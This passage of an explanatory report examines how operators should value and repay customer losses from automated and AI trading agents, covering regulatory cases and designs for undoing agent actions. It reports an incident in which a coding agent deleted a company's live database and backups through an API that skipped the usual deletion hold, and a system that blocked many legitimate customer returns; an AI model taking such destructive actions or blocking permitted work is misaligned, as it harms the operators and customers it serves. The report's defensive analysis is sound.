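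The operator should report every run, along with the average, the range and the margin of error on the average. With these ten runs, the margin is about $5,000 either way at 95% confidence. A hundred runs with the same spread would reduce it to about $1,400. More runs would not narrow the spread, because that comes from the agent's variability.

#### Who should bear the doubt

The customer chose an agent whose results vary and would have received one of its possible outcomes, lucky or unlucky. Paying the average loss is fair to both sides, and an operator that did so in every case would pay roughly the right total.

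The average should include any reruns that end below the customer's actual $70,000. Suppose nine reruns end at $106,000 and one ends at $40,000. Counting the bad run as a $30,000 saving gives an average loss of $29,400. Richens and colleagues' harm formula would count that run as zero and give $32,400. The lower figure is better for compensation because the customer had accepted the chance of a bad run.

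Uncertainty about the loss should count against the operator if the operator caused it. In *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures* (1946), the US Supreme Court held that a wrongdoer bears the risk of uncertainty created by its own wrong, although damages still cannot rest on guesswork. If the operator kept poor logs and has to guess at the agent's starting position, it would be reasonable to award an amount near the top of the range, such as the $43,000 loss implied by the second-best of the ten reruns.

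#### What can go wrong with reruns

Hindsight is the most serious problem with rerunning the agent to estimate missed profit. If the model was trained after the loss, its training data may show which shares rose, and an agent that can search the live web can look this up. Either would make the missed profit look larger than it was. Using the original model avoids the problem with training data, but its developer may have withdrawn it by the time of the dispute. Simulated orders also do not move prices, so reruns will exaggerate profits in a thin market.

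The operator also has an interest in the result. It could run the agent in small batches and stop when the average looks low. Agreeing on the number of runs beforehand would prevent this. The customer's expert should also be able to repeat the runs.

Even reruns done honestly show only what this agent would have done. If the agent traded poorly, the reruns will produce a low figure, and the operator will pay less because it supplied a bad agent. Where the operator promised reasonable care, a competently managed account is the better comparison. A court might also find reruns speculative, since the New York judge rejected even the S&P 500. Reruns are most convincing when they agree with a simpler estimate.

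### FTX and the customers who wanted their coins back

All these calculations assume that the operator can pay in full. If it can't, its customers have to divide whatever is left, and the valuation date affects how much each of them gets.

The crypto exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. It had 105 bitcoin left, although customers had deposited nearly 100,000, according to CoinDesk's *Delaware Judge Approves FTX Estate's Bankruptcy Plan* (2024). American bankruptcy law values claims as of the day of the filing, so FTX's new managers drew up a table of that day's prices to convert each customer's coins into dollars. An expert took the prices from trades on trusted exchanges in the hour before the filing, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *In re FTX Trading Ltd.* (2024).

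This method valued a bitcoin at $16,871. FTX's collapse had helped push the price down from above $20,000 about a week earlier. By the time the court approved the method in early 2024, a bitcoin cost $42,154, according to Protos' *FTX customers to be repaid at $16,871 bitcoin prices*.

More than 80 customers had sent the court letters of protest, according to ABI's *Former FTX Customers Complain About Losing Out on Rise in Crypto*. The crypto news site Blockworks quoted one who called the plan a "second act of theft". Some customers pointed to FTX's terms of service, which said that they owned their coins. If those terms settled the question, FTX would owe customers the coins themselves, whatever the current price.

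#### Why the court chose dollars

FTX's lawyers argued that the coins were gone and that buying so many on the open market would be impossible. Judge John Dorsey agreed and approved the plan in October 2024. 96% of the creditors who voted had supported it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware upheld the approval in August 2025 in *Kihyuk Nam v. FTX Recovery Trust*.

A single valuation date also keeps one customer from gaining at another's expense. Suppose a failed exchange owes one customer a bitcoin and another $16,871 in cash, and has $33,742 to share between them. At the filing-date price, each gets $16,871. If the bitcoin is valued at $42,154, the first customer gets about $24,100 and the second about $9,600, even though their claims were worth the same on the day the exchange failed.

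Some tokens were worth far less than their market price. Three groups of creditors valued their claims to tokens called MAPS, OXY and SRM at more than $800 million in total. FTX held over 95% of the supply of each, so selling its holdings would have made the price collapse. The bankruptcy court valued MAPS at zero. In *Maps Vault Limited v. FTX Trading Ltd.*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware rejected an appeal over MAPS and OXY and wrote that the claims as a whole came to "next to nothing". A customer whose agent lost a few hundred such tokens would have a better argument for the market price, because replacing them would not require anyone to sell the rest of the supply.

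#### What customers have received

FTX (2026) announced that it would make its fifth distribution, of about $900 million, on 31 July 2026. According to the crypto news outlet Unchained, this brought total repayments to 105% of claims for most customers and 120% for the smallest creditors. FTX had already paid out nearly $10 billion, according to The Block's *FTX to distribute roughly $900 million to creditors* (2026).

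The amount above 100% is interest. PwC, the accounting firm involved in liquidating FTX's Bahamian company, says that claims earn 9% a year in simple interest from the day of the filing, on whatever remains unpaid. When repayments began in early 2025, a claim had earned about 20%, so a customer who had received 105% was still waiting for most of the interest.

For someone who had held one bitcoin, 105% comes to about $17,700. That would have bought about a quarter of a bitcoin in February 2026, when Bithumb made its mistake and the price was roughly $71,000. But a customer who had held dollars got all of them back with some interest.

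FTX's preferred shareholders have also received $95 million, counting the July payment. Shareholders normally get nothing until a bankrupt company has paid its creditors in full. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Clear to Repay Customers as Firms Seek Slice of $1 Billion* (2024) called the outcome unusual and linked the shareholders' money to assets that the authorities had seized. Customers who have recovered only a quarter of their bitcoin have reason to resent those payments. Fairness between customers is a reason not to repay bitcoin holders at dollar holders' expense, but it doesn't justify giving shareholders any surplus before the bitcoin holders have their coins back.

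None of the reasons that favored dollars in the FTX case applies to a solvent operator whose agent loses one customer's bitcoin. The operator can buy one bitcoin without moving the market, and no other customer has to pay for it.

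## Repaying many customers after one automated error

Unlike FTX, whose customers had to share too little money, a solvent operator can pay everyone in full. But when one fault affects thousands of accounts, calculating each customer's loss may cost more than repaying it. Suppose a bad update makes 10,000 agents buy too much of a fund, and each customer loses about $60. If it costs $300 to work out what each account would have held without the error, the operator will spend $3 million to distribute $600,000. Applying one formula to every account costs far less, but it will overpay some customers and underpay others.

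Investment firms that trade using computer models have dealt with this problem for years. The table compares their settlements with two regulators, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

| Case | Fault | Concealment | Basis of repayment | Repaid | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg (SEC, 2011) | A coding error disabled a risk control | From clients, for more than nine months | Estimated loss in each month | $216.8 million | $25 million |
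| Two Sigma (SEC, 2025) | A researcher secretly changed the models | From the firm | Shortfall in returns | $165 million | $90 million |
| BlueCrest (SEC, 2020) | The firm moved its best traders to a staff fund | From clients | Management fees | $170 million, including the penalty | $37.3 million |
| BlueCrest (FCA, 2025) | The same | The same | Share of management fees | $101 million | None, but a public censure |

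### Deciding who was affected

AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions using a model that chose shares with little human involvement. One part of the model rated companies, and another measured risks shared by many companies, such as the risks of a particular industry. An "optimizer" then used both results to build a portfolio. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), two programmers connected a new risk component to the optimizer in April 2007 without converting decimals into percentages. The optimizer would have read a risk of 5%, written as 0.05, as 0.05%. It therefore gave shared risks almost no weight, and portfolios could become too concentrated in a few industries.

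An employee found the error in June 2009. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder, told staff to keep quiet about it and not to fix it yet. The firm corrected the model that autumn but kept blaming its poor results on market volatility. It told clients about the error in April 2010, two weeks after SEC examiners arrived at its offices.

The error had cost money in 608 of AXA Rosenberg's 1,421 client portfolios. The firm had to repay losses from the whole period, including the two years before anybody noticed the error. In *Quantitative Investment Models, Errors, and the Federal Securities Laws*, Pittman (2017), a lawyer who has represented the firm, objects that this made it pay without proof of fault, because most of the alleged violations happened after the error was discovered.

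Another SEC finding weakens this objection: nobody had independently checked the programmers' code before the firm started using it, which suggests carelessness from the beginning. Clients who lost money in 2008 also needed it back as much as those who lost it in 2009. Concealment is a better reason for a penalty than for starting repayment later. The SEC separately made Rosenberg pay $2.5 million and accept a lifetime ban from the industry.

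A fault can also affect customers by stopping their agents from buying. Searching the records for mistaken orders will not find these customers, so the operator has to compare what each customer asked for with what the agent did.

### Choosing a common formula

AXA Rosenberg hired Cornerstone Research, a firm of economists, to estimate the losses. For each month, Cornerstone estimated how much risk the error had added to a portfolio and how much that added risk had earned or lost. It applied the result to the money invested, then assumed that the client would have reinvested the difference.

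Suppose a $1 million portfolio held too many bank shares, which cost it 0.5% in one month, and too many energy shares, which earned it 0.2%. The error cost the portfolio a net 0.3%, or $3,000. If the portfolio then rose 1% the next month, the missing money would have grown to $3,030. With this method, nobody has to guess which shares the model would have bought.

Even so, Pittman says the analysis took more than six months. The calculation also stopped when the firm fixed each portfolio in autumn 2009, although the payments weren't due until April 2011. The SEC's order mentions no interest for that gap of about a year and a half. Simple interest at 6% would have added about $270 to a $3,000 loss.

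The crypto exchange Binance announced a much simpler formula after prices crashed on 10 October 2025. Three tokens that customers had pledged as security for their trading fell much further on Binance than elsewhere, and the exchange's software closed many customers' positions. Binance said it would pay the difference between the price at which it had closed a position and the market price at midnight, a total of about $283 million. If Binance had sold a customer's 10,000 tokens at $0.70 and the midnight price was $0.99, the customer would get $2,900.

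Binance chose this formula without an order from a regulator. It needs only two prices and the size of the holding, so a company can pay within days. But the midnight price also reflects market movements after the sale, and the formula can't distinguish customers who lost their positions because of Binance's odd prices from those who would have lost them anyway in a market-wide crash.

#### Refunding fees instead of losses

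BlueCrest, a hedge fund group, managed a flagship fund for outside clients. In October 2011 it launched another fund for its own partners and staff, and over the next four years it moved a significant number of traders there. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) explains that BlueCrest gave much of the clients' money to a semi-automated system that tried to track those traders but sometimes did worse. Clients did not know about the change. Members of the body that made the decisions owned 93% of the staff fund, according to an SEC release quoted by Singer in *Securities Industry Commentator*.

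BlueCrest did this on purpose, so it was not an error in the usual sense. An operator could do the same to its customers by using its best agent for its own money and a weaker one for theirs.

The SEC (2020) announced that all $170 million of BlueCrest's settlement would go to harmed investors. Mondaq's *Adviser Settles SEC Charges for Disclosure Failures That Harmed Investors* breaks this down into about $107.6 million in surrendered gains, $25.2 million in interest and a $37.3 million penalty. In the AXA Rosenberg case, the penalty went to the US Treasury instead.

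The American money compensated US investors for their management fees, according to the FCA (2025). For most other investors, the FCA's *Voluntary Application for Imposition of Requirement* (2025) sets out a similar formula:

payment = $101 million × fees the investor paid ÷ fees all eligible investors paid

If eligible investors had paid $400 million in fees in total, an investor who had paid $200,000 would get $50,500. BlueCrest doesn't have to estimate what its traders would have earned for the client fund, which people could argue about for years.

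But fees can be a poor measure of the loss. An investor with $1 million in a fund that charges 2% pays $20,000 a year in fees. If the traders would have earned 5 percentage points more than the automated system that year, the investor missed $50,000. Neither distribution accounts for this loss, or for what the staff fund gained from having the better traders. A fee refund is a reasonable minimum for a service that was worse than promised, but it leaves most of the benefit of BlueCrest's decision with the people who made that decision.

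#### Whether a regulator can order more than a court would

Claims Journal's *Platt’s BlueCrest Agrees to Pay Out $101 Million to Investors* (2025) reports that the FCA had first asked for more than $700 million. BlueCrest challenged the FCA's power to demand this. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Upper Tribunal clarifies limits on FCA's powers to impose single firm redress* reports that the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals against the FCA, sided with BlueCrest in 2023 and rejected the regulator's broad reading of its power to impose a repayment scheme on a single firm.

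The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in October 2024. It held that the FCA can sometimes order payment for losses that customers could not recover in court, according to Martinez's *FCA wins appeal in BlueCrest $700m redress scheme case*. A&O Shearman's *Court of Appeal confirms FCA power to impose single firm redress schemes* explains that part of the reasoning concerned firms that profit from breaking their duties without causing customers a loss that the courts recognise. The judges thought it would be very surprising if the FCA could do nothing in such cases.

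BlueCrest appealed to the UK Supreme Court but settled a month before the hearing, so the Court of Appeal's ruling stands. The ruling could help customers who received a worse agent than they paid for and can't prove what a better one would have earned. However, the FCA settled for about 14% of what it first demanded, which suggests that a regulator with the power to demand payment may still find the amount hard to defend.

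### When the same fault makes some accounts richer

One fault can raise the value of some accounts and lower the value of others, or do both to the same account at different times. The reasoning in the *Bartlett* case supports subtracting an account's gains from its losses, but the operator still has to choose what period to include.

Pittman says that Cornerstone subtracted gains from losses only within the same month, so a gain in February would not reduce what a client was owed for January. Pittman adds that calculating by quarter would have been just as reasonable and might have given different totals. If the only aim is compensation, it seems best to subtract gains from losses over the whole period of the error. The monthly method is more generous to customers, and it is easier to justify when a firm has hidden the error and clients might have left after a bad month if they had known.

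Combining different customers' results is much harder to defend. If an error costs one customer $5,000 and earns another $7,000, the group's $2,000 net gain doesn't compensate the first customer. The exception is an error that gives one customer what belongs to another. If an operator buys 200 shares for two customers but credits all of them to one, it should move the other customer's shares to the correct account.

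#### Two Sigma's gains and losses

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, used many models to forecast share prices. FX News Group's *SEC charges quantitative model developer with defrauding Two Sigma* summarises the SEC's complaint against a researcher named Wu, who allegedly made secret changes to at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. Each model was supposed to produce its own forecast, but the changes made them largely copy other models. Two Sigma then traded different amounts from what it had intended.

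According to the SEC's January 2025 order against Two Sigma, some funds and accounts fell short by about $165 million, while others did better by more than $400 million. Two Sigma voluntarily repaid the shortfall during the investigation. The penalty reflected the firm's own failings. Employees had recognised weaknesses in the controls on its models by 2019, but the firm did not address them until 2023.

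Two Sigma paid the accounts that had lost, and the SEC did not make the others give up their gains. If Two Sigma had combined the results of all the accounts, it would have owed nothing, because as a group they came out at least $235 million ahead.

Repaying the clients who lost money and letting the others keep their gains was fair to ordinary clients. The gains came from the market, not from the clients who lost, and the clients who gained had been exposed to risks they hadn't agreed to. But the rule is expensive for the firm. If an error is equally likely to add or remove $1,000 in each of 1,000 accounts, the firm will pay about $500,000 even though its customers' gains and losses roughly cancel out. The firm should still bear that cost, because it controls the software.

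The case for letting insiders keep their gains is weaker. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that funds for Two Sigma's own staff were among those that benefited. An operator should not profit from a failure in its own controls, so such gains could go toward repaying customers. The same applies to performance fees. If an operator takes 20% of profits and an error adds $1,000 to a customer's profit, the operator earns an extra $200 and should return it.

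### How investment advisers handle trading errors

Two Sigma's repayment resembles what investment advisers usually do after a trading error, such as buying the wrong shares. Pittman describes the common policy as one-sided, because the adviser covers any loss from the error, while the client keeps any gain made before it is corrected. If an adviser mistakenly buys 100 shares at $50 and sells them at $47, it pays the client $300. If it sells them at $53, the client keeps the $300 gain.

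The main official source for this practice is a letter that SEC staff sent in 1988 to Charles Lerner, an official at the US Labor Department, which oversees private pension plans. The staff wrote that an adviser "is responsible for any losses" from an inaccurate order it places for a client, though their contract may change this. Hedge fund contracts often do. Pittman notes that hedge fund managers generally compensate a fund only for losses caused by gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness.

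The adviser also can't charge its clients for the error without telling them. American law lets an adviser use clients' money to pay a broker more than the lowest commission if the broker provides useful research or trading services in return. An adviser might therefore ask a broker to cover a $3,000 error and repay it by sending it more trades at high commissions. CCBJ's *Securities and Exchange Commission Proposed Guidance Scope Section 28(e)* reports that the SEC's proposed guidance excluded the correction of advisers' errors from this legal protection. Final guidance from the SEC (2006) requires that a service help the adviser make investment decisions, and fixing a mistaken order hardly does that. In 1991 the SEC acted against an adviser, Jack Allen Pirrie, who had used credits earned from clients' commissions to cover an error without telling them.

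An operator could do something similar by refunding a customer and then raising that customer's fees, or by sending orders to a trading firm that pays the operator but gives customers worse prices.

#### Bad trades and bad judgment

Pittman argues that these rules should not apply to errors in investment models. A mistyped order has one correct version, but a model is a research tool, and developers constantly find and fix mistakes in it. Many different portfolios may be acceptable, so nobody can be sure what a manager would have bought without the error. Pittman compares the manager to a driver who misses an exit and takes another route, which may be quicker. On this view, managers should have to take reasonable care but should not have to guarantee perfect software.

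This is a good argument against compensating customers every time an agent misjudges a company's prospects. It is less convincing for an error like AXA Rosenberg's, which disabled a control that the firm had told clients it was using. The SEC can also bring a case without proving deliberate concealment. Katten's *SEC Sues Asset Managers for Using Untested, Error Filled Quantitative Investment Models* (2018) describes a case in which the SEC alleged only negligence, and which cost the firms and two executives about $98 million.

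A useful test for whether an AI agent has made a trading error is whether it failed to follow the clear meaning of the customer's instructions or of the operator's own description of the agent. If it misread a $1,000 limit as $10,000 in every account, the operator should treat that as a trading error, even if the mistake happened inside the model.

### Small payments and missing customers

A payment can be too small to be worth sending. Pittman reports that American funds commonly compensate individual investors only when an error exceeds 0.5% of the fund's value, although the SEC has never officially set that threshold. An investor with $2 million in such a fund could therefore lose almost $10,000 and get nothing.

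For AI agents, it makes more sense to base the minimum repayment on the cost of sending it. Adding $4 to an existing account costs very little, so the operator should pay current customers whatever they are owed. It might set a $10 minimum for former customers, because paying them may require a cheque or proof of identity. It should not keep the amounts it leaves unpaid, since 50,000 claims of $4 come to $200,000.

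Former customers are also harder to find. BlueCrest had 12 months from the FCA's final notice of October 2025 to write to investors, some of whom had left more than a decade earlier. The scheme requires it to remind those who do not reply. Heirs can claim, but someone who bought another investor's claim cannot. Investors who have not accepted and completed the paperwork by January 2028 lose their share.

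BlueCrest must divide the unclaimed money among the investors who accepted. Suppose three investors are due $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000, and the third never replies. The other two split the $2,000 in proportion to their fees and end up with $6,250 and $3,750. In the AXA Rosenberg case, unclaimed money was to go to the US Treasury. That rule made sense because AXA Rosenberg's clients were already due their full estimated losses, so any extra would have overpaid them. BlueCrest's investors are sharing a fixed sum far below the regulator's first demand, so a larger share is unlikely to give them a windfall.

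### Checking the sums

The SEC required AXA Rosenberg to show that it had repaid its clients. The firm had 20 days to put the money into escrow and 30 days to submit Cornerstone's list of what each client would receive. It had to finish paying within 60 days and, within 90, account for every payment and for its efforts to find anyone it had missed. The SEC (2012) later reported that clients had recovered all $217 million of their losses.

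BlueCrest can run its own scheme or appoint an administrator, and it must report to the FCA every three months. It must pay the running costs itself instead of taking them from the $101 million. Investors who accept have to give up any other claims against BlueCrest over the two funds, which is a significant condition for somebody with an unusually large loss. An operator that settles claims this way should show customers how it calculated their payments and let them submit evidence of a bigger loss before they sign.

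A mistake in a shared formula affects every payment, so the operator should test the formula before paying anyone. In the example of the 10,000 agents, fully reconstructing 100 accounts chosen at random would cost $30,000. If, on average, those customers had lost $75 and the formula gave them $60, the operator would have good reason to think it would underpay the whole group by roughly $150,000.

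## Building agents whose financial actions can be undone

An operator can avoid some of these calculations by building agents so that software can undo their actions. Most designs borrow from databases. A database normally treats a task as all or nothing. It locks the records the task needs, makes the changes, and discards them all if any one fails. That works when the task takes a fraction of a second, but if it takes hours, everyone else who needs those records has to wait.

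In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a long task split into short steps that each finish and release their records. Each step has a compensating action, a new action that offsets it. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order.

A compensating action does not always restore the earlier state, because conditions may have changed since the original step. Suppose an agent wrongly buys 100 shares at $50 and its compensating action sells them at $48. The customer has lost $200 plus the fees on both trades. The software may record a successful recovery even though the operator still owes the customer money.

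Small losses also add up over several steps. Suppose a customer tells an agent to move $5,000 from an American fund into shares of a German company. The agent sells 100 fund units at $50 and changes the dollars into euros, but the broker refuses the share purchase. The agent has to undo the steps in reverse order, changing the euros back into dollars before buying the fund units again. If each exchange costs 0.5%, it ends up with about $4,950. If the fund has meanwhile risen to $50.50, 100 units cost $5,050, and the customer is $100 short even though every compensating action worked. The agent could have avoided this by first checking, at no cost, that the broker allowed the purchase.

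### Four classes of action

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes by how far the agent can undo them, and calls the harmless class "idempotent".

| Class | Financial example | What remains after undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Reading an account balance | There is nothing to undo |
| Reversible | Placing an order that nobody has filled yet | Nothing, once the agent cancels the order |
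| Compensable | Buying shares | The change in price, the fees and sometimes tax |
| Irreversible | Sending tokens to a stranger's address | The whole loss, unless the stranger returns them |

An action can move from one class to another within seconds. An order to buy shares can be cancelled until somebody fills it, and then the agent can only sell the shares at the new price. The class also depends on the size of the trade. Selling 100 shares of a large company hardly moves the price, but selling 5% of a small token's supply can make the token's price collapse. The software should therefore check the class just before each action instead of giving every tool a permanent label.

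Zhai and colleagues argue that better planning cannot remove the cost of undoing an action, because even the best planner cannot recall a payment that has settled. They think the cost will fall only if developers build tools whose effects can be undone, or arrange tasks so that irreversible steps come late. Their argument holds for payments already made, but a more capable agent should make fewer wrong payments.

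They also studied how much to undo when a customer changes the instructions partway through a task. Under their rule, the agent goes back to just before the first action that conflicts with the new instructions. In tests on simulated tasks such as arranging travel, this gave results about as good as starting again and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. Their proof that the rule is the cheapest assumes that undoing more steps never costs less. Markets can break that assumption, since selling one more holding might bring a profit, but that profit wouldn't justify selling something the customer still wants.

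### Recovery from a log

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, turned the saga into an add-on for existing agents. It works in six stages:

1. Log. RAC records each tool call before it runs and adds the result afterwards.
2. Retry. If a call fails for a temporary reason, such as an overloaded server, RAC waits and tries again.
3. Try an alternative. A language model looks for another tool that could do the same job.
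4. Order by dependency. If that fails too, RAC uses the log to work out which actions relied on earlier ones, so that it can undo the later ones first.
5. Compensate. RAC finds the tool that undoes each action, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", and takes details such as the confirmation number from the log.
6. Report. RAC tells the agent what failed and what it undid, or that a compensating action failed.

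In the German shares example, retrying would not help because the broker's refusal is permanent. RAC might find another broker. Otherwise, it would change the euros back into dollars and then buy the fund units.

Developers can specify the tool that undoes each action. If they don't, a language model chooses one. If RAC finds no way to undo an action, it assumes the action had no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this default because many ordinary actions, such as printing a message, have no opposite, and stopping at each one would make the agent useless. The default is dangerous for money because a wire transfer may have no undo tool, so RAC could skip it and report a complete rollback. Operators should reverse the default for any tool that can move money.

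#### How well it worked

The researchers first tried RAC on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They compared it with a plain agent and with SagaLLM, which plans the task and its recovery in advance. A system could succeed by completing the task, or by declining it and passing the customer to a person, as long as it left nothing half done.

| Type of task | Plain agent | SagaLLM | RAC |
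|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecom | 45% | 100% | 99% |

RAC was therefore no more reliable than SagaLLM on these tasks. Its advantage was clearer on harder problems with failures the instructions hadn't mentioned. On one unsolvable scheduling problem, with the usual limits removed, SagaLLM replanned ten times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before stopping. If each had been a cancellation with a $10 fee, the attempted repair would have cost about $340,000.

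In the hardest test, which resembled a real booking problem, the agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, and the agent then had to cancel the other two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs using Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three using GPT-5.4, a stronger model. The plain agent failed every time with both. Three runs are too few to show that the stronger model was worse, and newer models may do better. But customers would not accept this failure rate in a system meant to protect them when a booking goes wrong.

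RAC also undoes everything when it rolls back. If an agent rebalances nine holdings correctly and fails on the tenth, reversing all nine would cost the customer nine more sets of fees. People in the harm-recovery study by Li and colleagues tended to prefer narrowly targeted fixes, so Zhai and colleagues' rule of stopping at the first conflict would suit them better.

### Looking for a way back before acting

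RAC searches for a way to undo an action only after something has failed. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches before the action goes ahead. A person first writes down which tools undo which, under what conditions and at what cost. When the agent proposes an action, POLAR works backward through these rules to build a recovery path that people can inspect, and scores it from 0 to 1.

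An exact undo can score 1. An undo that leaves a loss scores less:

score = confidence in the rule × (1 − weight given to the loss)

Suppose a developer has 95% confidence that the agent can resell some shares and gives the likely loss a weight of 0.1. The step scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.1), or 0.855, above POLAR's usual threshold of 0.80. A path's score is the lowest score among its steps. If the agent also plans to send the sale proceeds to a stranger by an irreversible transfer, the path scores zero and POLAR blocks the action.

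Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on three types of τ²-bench task. It improved the average score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. The airline score of Qwen3-8B, a small model, rose from 0.351 to 0.462, but the retail score of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger one, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had blocked 150 attempts by GPT-OSS-120B to process a return, because it classed returns as having irreversible outside effects. Customers probably wanted many of those returns.

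Even the improvement on airline tasks may have little to do with recovery paths. In a separate test, a version of POLAR that had almost no usable undo rules, and so refused nearly every change, gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak agent may simply do better when something stops it from acting. POLAR also never carries out the recovery paths, so the tests do not show whether they would have worked.

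#### Saving the old values

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach, combining saved copies of the agent's own files and programs with compensating actions for changes on other computers. Suppose an agent changes a customer's address in a company database. Planarian saves the old address in the same operation that writes the new one. To roll back, it puts the saved values back in reverse order and then restores the agent's files. If it has no way to undo a request, it rejects the request before anything happens.

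On 50 database tasks, Planarian added only 3% to the total time, including the rollback. This is encouraging for an operator's internal records, but the tests did not include payments or trades, and restoring a ledger entry does not bring back money that has left the bank. Planarian also assumes that nobody else is changing the data the agent uses, but in a market other people constantly change prices and fill orders.

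The three systems differ most in how they handle an action they don't know how to undo. RAC allows it, while POLAR and Planarian block it. Blocking is safer, but it would prevent an agent from making many ordinary payments, so financial agents need to be able to ask a person.

Few systems can roll back. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works, mostly on agents that keep information between sessions, and found that only 27 had any rollback mechanism. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had become corrupted, or what resources it required. The survey is not exhaustive, but it included a targeted search for work on rollback, so it probably missed little of that work within the areas it covered.

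### Paying twice after a timeout or restore

An agent can lose money while recovering from a harmless fault. Suppose it asks a bank to pay a $500 invoice and the connection drops before the bank replies. The agent can't tell whether the bank received the request. If it does nothing, the supplier may go unpaid, and if it sends the request again, the supplier may get $1,000.

Ordinary payment software prevents duplicate payments with a request identifier, often called an idempotency key. The program attaches the same identifier to every attempt at a given payment. If the bank has already handled a request with that identifier, it returns the original result without paying again.

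AI agents can defeat this safeguard because a language model writes each request from scratch. It may create a new reference number or describe the payment differently, so the bank treats a repeated request as a separate payment. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested what happens when software restores an agent to a point before a completed transaction, so that the agent has no memory of it but the outside service still has it on record. The agent duplicated the transaction in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The services were simulated, and the researchers used only one model, but they also found reports of problems with the side effects of tool calls in all 12 agent frameworks they examined. Most of these problems involved repeated actions, including repeated charges reported by users of one framework, n8n.

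#### A fixed identifier

The remedy is to have a separate payment program, rather than the model, create the identifier, save it somewhere that a restore does not affect, and only then contact the bank. The identifier should identify the specific debt, such as "invoice 118 from this supplier". If it consisted only of the payee and the amount, the bank might mistake April's $500 rent for a repeat of March's.

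The identifier also has to be mandatory. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines a checkout system that requires an identifier in its ordinary web interface but makes it optional in the version for AI agents' tools. It uses a mathematical model to show that repeating a request without an identifier can duplicate both the payment and the order. It proposes making the identifier mandatory and tying it to the caller, the request details and the result. The shop could then detect a retry that used the same identifier but changed the amount from $500 to $550.

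Zheng and colleagues propose having a second language model compare each new request with a log of earlier ones. If the new request means the same thing as an earlier one, the agent would get the earlier result back. If it doesn't match any of them, the system would block it until someone confirmed it was new. This could help with services that don't accept identifiers, but Zheng and colleagues have not built it, and the second model could make mistakes too. For payments, ordinary software that looks up an invoice number is more dependable.

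#### Reconciling with the bank

Reconciliation means comparing the operator's records with the bank's. After an unclear response, the payment program should look up the payment before doing anything else.

- If the bank has paid, the program records the payment and stops.
- If the payment is pending, the program waits.
- If the bank has rejected it, the program can correct the problem and start a new attempt.
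- If the bank has no record of it, the program can send the request again with the same identifier.

This check matters more if the agent can switch payment methods. If a bank transfer appears to fail and the agent pays the invoice by card instead, both payments could go through, because the card company has never seen the bank's identifier. RAC's search for alternative tools could cause this problem. The operator needs its own record showing that invoice 118 may already be paid, and the payment program should check that record before using any method.

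Restoring the agent to an earlier state is often the wrong remedy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to analyze 95 failed runs, mostly of agents answering research questions. Restoring the agent's state would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. In 72% of the runs, the agent had seen or written something that contradicted the error before the run failed, but it usually did nothing about it. A separate program should therefore handle reconciliation instead of the agent that made the payment.

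### Hold periods and separate backups

A hold period delays an action so that somebody can cancel it. A mistaken payment is reversible during the hold because the money hasn't left. Circle's refundable token payments work similarly, with a contract holding the money in the meantime.

The PocketOS case shows how much a hold can matter. PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. Crane, the founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took a single command and nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old.

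Railway, the company hosting the database, already held deletions for 48 hours if a customer made them through its website, the route people normally used. The agent had used Railway's programming interface, which suited software but deleted data immediately. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account of the incident for Railway, reproduces the command, which included an access token.

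Crane and Railway both confirmed that PocketOS got its data back, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, which put the disruption at 30 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reported that the recovery was apparently complete and that Railway had extended the 48-hour hold to deletions made through its API. Abdelwahab explains that the new process delays deletions by default.

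The recovery depended on a snapshot that Railway had kept as a safeguard against this kind of deletion. Another customer had lost data through the same interface on 13 April, and a Railway employee told them on the company's support forum that the deletion was immediate and permanent (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). In a later thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, someone had deleted tables from inside a database. Railway's staff replied that this was a very different situation because the company's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole storage volume.

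A financial operator should therefore apply holds to every route an agent can use, keep its own backups where the agent's credentials don't work, and practice restoring them. Losing a database can cause financial loss even if no money moves. For example, a rental company without its records may not know which customers have paid or whom it owes a refund.

### Limiting what an agent can do before someone checks

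A spending cap limits the damage from actions that nobody can undo. It should apply to each payment and to the total over a day or week. With only a $500 limit on each payment, an agent could make 40 payments of $499 and spend $19,960. The payment system has to enforce the cap, because an agent could misread a limit written in its instructions.

A spending cap can also prevent an agent from correcting a mistake. If an agent wrongly sells $5,000 of shares and has a $1,000 daily limit on purchases, it can't buy them all back that day. The customer or operator should be able to approve a larger purchase to correct the mistake.

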